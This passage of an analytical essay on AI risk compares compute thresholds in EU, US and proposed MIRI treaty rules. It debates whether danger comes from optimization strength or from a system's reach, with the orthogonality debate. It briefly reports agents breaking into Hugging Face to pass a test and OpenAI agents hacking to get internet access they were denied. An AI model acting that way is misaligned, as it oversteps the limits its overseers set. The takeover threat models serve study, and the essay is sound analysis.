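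The Act sets a higher compute threshold for strength. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The developer must then assess and reduce such risks and report serious incidents, but can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also classify models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. It must consider criteria including a model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks, the tools it can use and its number of users.

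So the Act classifies models first by breadth and then by strength, which fits the weak kind view. More training brings extra duties for a general-purpose model, but these particular rules would not apply to a chess program even if its training took 10²⁶ operations.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, also considered both the strength and the kind of a model. It required developers to report to the government on models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

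The order therefore treated a narrow focus on biology as a reason for more caution, while the EU's rules for general-purpose models leave out narrow biological tools. These approaches suit different dangers, because a model limited to biology is less likely than a general agent to escape human control but may be more useful to someone who wants a weapon. A regulator worried about both dangers would need two thresholds.

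### A Go program with GPT-3's computing power

Training compute is easy to express as a number, but it measures only how much computation went into training, not what the system learned. For example, OpenAI researchers estimated that training AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, took about 1,860 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, so the total is about 1.6 × 10²³ operations. The research organization Epoch AI estimated about 3.4 × 10²³.

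For a language model, a common estimate is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words), so its training took about 3.2 × 10²³ operations. Training GPT-2, from 2019, took about 2 × 10²¹. The Go program therefore used roughly 100 times as much computing power as GPT-2 and about as much as GPT-3.

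AlphaGo Zero could only play Go, while GPT-3 could write essays, translate and produce simple computer code. A rule based only on compute would have rated the two as equally risky, and AlphaGo Zero as a hundred times riskier than GPT-2. This doesn't refute the quantity view, because neither AlphaGo Zero nor GPT-3 was very dangerous.

### An exception for biology

In 2023 Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He added that, if he could write the laws freely, he might make one exception for AI systems trained solely to solve problems in biology and biotechnology, as long as they were not trained on internet text or to the point where they began to talk or plan. He said he would drop the idea at once if it complicated the case for a halt.

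Most of these conditions concern the kind of optimization. They restrict a system's domain to biology, keep most information about people out of its world model, and rule out planning. Yudkowsky would consider letting developers train such systems even though he has argued that very hard research and taking over the world require similar kinds of search.

The last condition limits how much Yudkowsky concedes. If narrow data were enough to guarantee safety, there would be no need to stop training before a system began to plan. He seems to think that enough optimization could turn a biology model into a different kind of system. A defender of the strong quantity view could accept his exception, because it still limits how strong the model can become. Yudkowsky would exempt the same type of model that Biden's order held to a stricter threshold, because he was worried about AI taking over, while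 the order also addressed misuse.

### A treaty that counts operations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller ones would need none. Further training of existing models could not exceed 10²³ operations. Scher and colleagues kept the two main thresholds when they presented the proposal at a conference in 2026.

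The table compares how the three sets of rules would treat some well-known systems. The compute figures are rough estimates, and most of the systems are older than the rules. Researchers used Evo 2 and other models to design viruses that infect bacteria.

| System | Training operations | General-purpose under the EU guidelines? | Above the reporting threshold in the revoked US order? | MIRI's draft |
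|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 × 10²¹ | No | No | No approval needed |
| AlphaFold 2 | 3 × 10²¹ | No | No | No approval needed |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2–3 × 10²³ | No | No | Approval needed |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | Yes | No | Approval needed |
| Evo 2 | 2 × 10²⁴ | No | Yes | Banned without an exemption |

MIRI's draft treaty counts self-play as training, so a game-playing program gets no automatic exemption. But the treaty's technical body could exempt activities it considered safe, including work on self-driving vehicles and medical technology, though the United States or China could veto an exemption. Such projects could even go above 10²⁴ operations under supervision. The draft also permits and encourages research on specific applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, as long as it doesn't advance general cognitive abilities.

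These exemptions would make little sense if Scher and colleagues thought that any system became dangerous above some amount of optimization. They also define artificial superintelligence by more than strength, as AI with such superhuman cognitive performance that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". A system could hardly do that without knowing about people and being able to affect them. The exemptions may be partly political, since Scher and colleagues say they tried to balance effectiveness against what governments might accept. But their draft is still much closer to the weak kind view than its ceiling on compute suggests.

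Scher and colleagues would prefer to set limits based on what a system can do, but nobody can reliably predict this before training. Inspectors can, however, estimate computing power in advance and check it by monitoring chips. The researchers calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need around a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. The draft would therefore require owners to keep larger clusters in monitored facilities.

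Inspectors can also check some features of the kind of optimization before training. Under the draft, anyone seeking approval for a training run would have to give inspectors access to all the code and data. Inspectors could then see whether a supposed protein model would also be trained on emails and websites. They could not be sure that a network trained on approved data would never learn to plan, so they would still have to test the system during and after training.

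A fixed compute threshold also becomes less reliable over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, matching a system that takes about 8 × 10²⁵ operations to build today would take 10²⁴ in four years. The draft restricts research on more efficient training to slow this trend, and lets the technical body propose lower thresholds.

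## Are breadth and horizon just more optimization under another name?

MIRI's draft treaty counts computing operations and lets a technical body exempt some narrow systems. A defender of the quantity view could say that these exemptions are needed only because the treaty counts operations instead of measuring how strongly a system steers the world. AlphaZero steers a chess board very strongly but hardly steers the rest of the world, so on this reading it is not a counterexample to the quantity view.

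### Counting outcomes in the world

This is the best defence of the quantity view. We apply it by listing possible states of the world instead of positions on a board, and asking how unlikely the result would have been without the system.

Breadth and horizon then become part of the amount. A system that decides one event a week that would otherwise be a coin toss does 1 bit of optimization a week. A broader system that decides ten such independent events a week does 10 bits a week, or 520 over a year.

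The data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, gives the defence some support. If a system affects the world only through its outputs, it can't do more bits of optimization on anything further away than it does on those outputs. The amount a chess program optimizes its moves therefore limits how much it can optimize anything else. In practice it stays far below that limit, because almost nothing else depends on the moves.

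This way of counting includes things that have little to do with intelligence. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one reader imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world by your own standards and one that gives you a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but pressing the first counts as vastly more optimization. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* had asked what distinguishes optimization power from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely goals.

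This may be an advantage for measuring danger, since a system with access to a powerful button is more dangerous than one without. But the button is an affordance, one of the features we should look at if danger depends on the kind of optimization.

Horizon is harder than breadth to treat as just more optimization. A thermostat that runs for ten years accumulates ten years' worth of bits of optimization without ever looking ahead. If we measure optimization only by its results, we can't distinguish the thermostat from a system that planned the whole decade at the start, but only the planner could have a reason to keep people from switching it off.

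### A chess game and a plan

Suppose a chess program picks the best of 30 legal moves, 40 times. Compared with choosing moves at random, this is 40 × log₂ 30, or about 196 bits of optimization. Another system picks one plan in a billion for acting in the world, which is about 30 bits. The chess program has been about 10⁵⁰ times as selective, but the plan could matter far more.

Suppose the plan is to black out a city that would otherwise have a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing power tomorrow. The figures change completely with the outcomes we count:

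| Choice | Outcomes counted | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 40 winning chess moves | Sequences of moves | 196 |
| The same 40 moves | Win, draw or loss, if all three were equally likely | 1.6 |
| The same 40 moves | Whether the city has power | 0 |
| A plan that causes a blackout | Possible plans | 30 |
| The same plan | Whether the city has power | 10 |

So the count ranks these systems by danger only after someone has chosen which outcomes to count.

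The chess program's moves are harmless because no computer treats them as commands and because the program chooses them only to win, not because it has too few bits. In principle, 196 bits could spell out about 24 characters of text, enough for a short computer command.

Even with a better formula, we may still have to choose which outcomes matter. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks for a formula that gives more credit for outcomes that are much better by the optimizer's own standard. The result of one version changes if we add a terrible outcome that has no chance of happening. The result of another doubles if we double the numbers that express how good each outcome is, although this doesn't change the optimizer's preferences. A formula without these faults would still measure what matters to the optimizer, which may not be what matters to people.

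Legg and Hutter built breadth into their measure of intelligence by adding up an agent's performance over many environments, with more weight on simpler ones. Hibbard (2008) showed that the measure is biased unless someone restricts the abstract computer that sets the weights. He also proved a "no free lunch" result for a simplified version of the measure. Results of this kind show that no agent does better than another on average if all environments count equally. For example, if one environment rewards going left and another rewards going right, an agent that always goes left and one that always goes right each get half the available reward. To rank the two agents, someone has to decide which environment matters more.

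### What the defence gives up

If optimization can be measured over any set of outcomes, the quantity view is false, because it ranks a harmless chess program far above a system that can black out a city. The view comes closer to being true if only outcomes that people care about count. But to estimate how strongly a system could steer those outcomes, we have to examine the properties that the kind view emphasizes, namely what information the system has about the world, how far ahead it plans and what it can do.

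The revised view is also a weaker claim, since hardly anyone in this dispute denies that a system able to steer what happens to people could do them great harm. Even so, "whatever its target" is too strong. The vaccination campaign that eradicated smallpox brought about a very unlikely outcome that people cared about a great deal, and it did great good.

A defender can reply that the revised view still predicts that strong optimization over the world is dangerous even when its target looks harmless. Someone could reasonably deny this, so it isn't true by definition. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) illustrates the prediction with an AI that threatens humanity only because its goal is to make more paperclips. The agents that broke into Hugging Face while trying to pass a test are some evidence for it, though they did far less harm than the prediction implies.

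The theory behind the prediction is incomplete. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes that nobody has yet found a satisfactory general way to formalize the claim that agents with very different goals will seek power, or a formal argument for it.

The prediction also no longer separates the two views, because strong general agents are dangerous under the weak version of the kind view too. The remaining dispute is whether enough optimization strength in a narrow domain eventually extends to the wider world. A theorem prover might, for example, start to model the computer it runs on because this helps it find proofs. Whether this happens depends on what training and search produce, not on how we define optimization.

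### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, find a similar ambiguity in the standard argument for existential risk, the risk that AI could bring about human extinction. They reconstruct the argument with two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

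They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first premise it has to mean general intelligence, like a person's but much greater. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. If so, the conclusion doesn't follow.

They then ask whether instrumental intelligence could be enough for both. AlphaZero already has superhuman instrumental intelligence, and they ask how such a program could begin to consider anything outside its game. Omohundro's chess robot becomes a threat only when it steps out of the "frame" of chess and thinks about electricity supplies and its opponents' psychology. People can do this too. An adult playing chess with a child might realize that the point is for both to enjoy it, and let the child win.

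Müller and Cannon argue that a system able to widen its frame this far should also be able to question its goal. They imagine a vastly improved Go program that realizes it could win by robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or by killing everyone. They think it is arbitrary to assume the program could have those thoughts but not the thought that some things matter more than winning at Go.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that the program could have that thought but would judge it by the goal it already has. If a paperclip maximizer considers preserving ecosystems instead, it will choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, which will usually be its present one. He gives one exception, in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy all the paperclips it finds unless the maximizer changes its goal,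 and offers a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximizer complies.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung adds that a system could write excellent ethics papers without having any motive to act on them. He points to game-playing systems that learned to collect points by moving endlessly in circles, and whose goal became no more sensible as their skill grew. But he leaves open whether training on just any goal could produce broad competence in the real world.

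A reader in the discussion *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* offered AIXI-tl as a counterexample. AIXI-tl is a mathematical design for a very general agent that would never change its goal, though it needs far too much computation to run. Another participant answered that AIXI can't reason about its goals, so it isn't evidence that an agent could reason about its goals and still keep them, and Müller and Cannon agreed. People are probably better counterexamples, since some highly intelligent people have thought hard about their goals and still pursued terrible ones.

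Häggström accepts that his reply would fail if there were objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and feel compelled to follow. He doubts that such truths exist, and says the possibility lowers the risk without removing it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects to separating intelligence from values on different grounds, arguing that evolved intelligence always involves values because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. This is plausible for animals, but an AI system doesn't need to find food or avoid predators, and developers choose what it learns from.

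The replies convincingly rebut the idea that a more intelligent system would reason its way out of a bad goal. But they assume an intelligence that is broad as well as instrumental. Bostrom's definition, quoted in *The domain of orthogonality*, covers means-ends reasoning "in general", and AlphaZero is good at this only in board games. Dung notes that an AI might overpower humanity even if it were better than people in only some strategically important areas. Chess isn't one of them, so Müller and Cannon's question about AlphaZero remains open even if their conclusion about morality is wrong.

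They expect that instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly, and say this might even be a catastrophic risk.

### Multiplying strength by kind

Between the two strong views is the position that strength and kind multiply:

danger = strength × reach

To illustrate the weak form of the kind view, suppose danger is strength multiplied by reach, where reach is a single score combining a system's domain, world model, horizon and affordances. Danger stays low if either number is close to zero. A chess program with a strength of 100 and a reach of 0.001 has a danger score of 0.1, while a general agent with a strength of 10 and a reach of 0.5 has a score of 5. Doubling each system's strength adds 0.1 to the chess program's score and 5 to the agent's, so the same improvement matters 50 times as much for the agent.

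Under the formula, if strength can grow without limit, any reach above zero eventually produces a high score, and the strong quantity view returns. Chess avoids this because the game limits strength. In the example of 40 moves, even a program that plays perfectly can do no more than 196 bits of optimization. Tasks in the wider world rarely have such a clear limit, so someone has to keep a system's reach small as the system gets stronger.

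Of the three dangers, loss of control fits the formula best because it requires both strength and reach, much as Carlsmith requires all three of his conditions. But strength and reach aren't independent. OpenAI's agents used their hacking skill to get internet access that the company had tried to deny them, so greater strength also gave them greater reach. For agents like these, danger could grow faster than strength. Like the frameworks for scoring AI systems, the formula leaves out a system's willingness to stay within its limits.

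Proxy failure fits only partly. The number of people a system affects multiplies the harm, as with social media feeds. But a feed-ranking algorithm may have no model of people and no long-term plan, so a reach score that required either would wrongly put its danger near zero. Stronger optimization doesn't always add to the harm either, since even a flawed proxy can withstand some optimization before it fails, and a perfect one wouldn't fail however many people the system affected.

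For misuse, the reach that matters is that of the person using the software, and the formula fails if it counts only the system's own. Urbina and Ekins' drug-discovery software couldn't order a chemical or send an email, and the only information it had about people was what poisons them. Judged by its own reach, it would rank close to a chess program.
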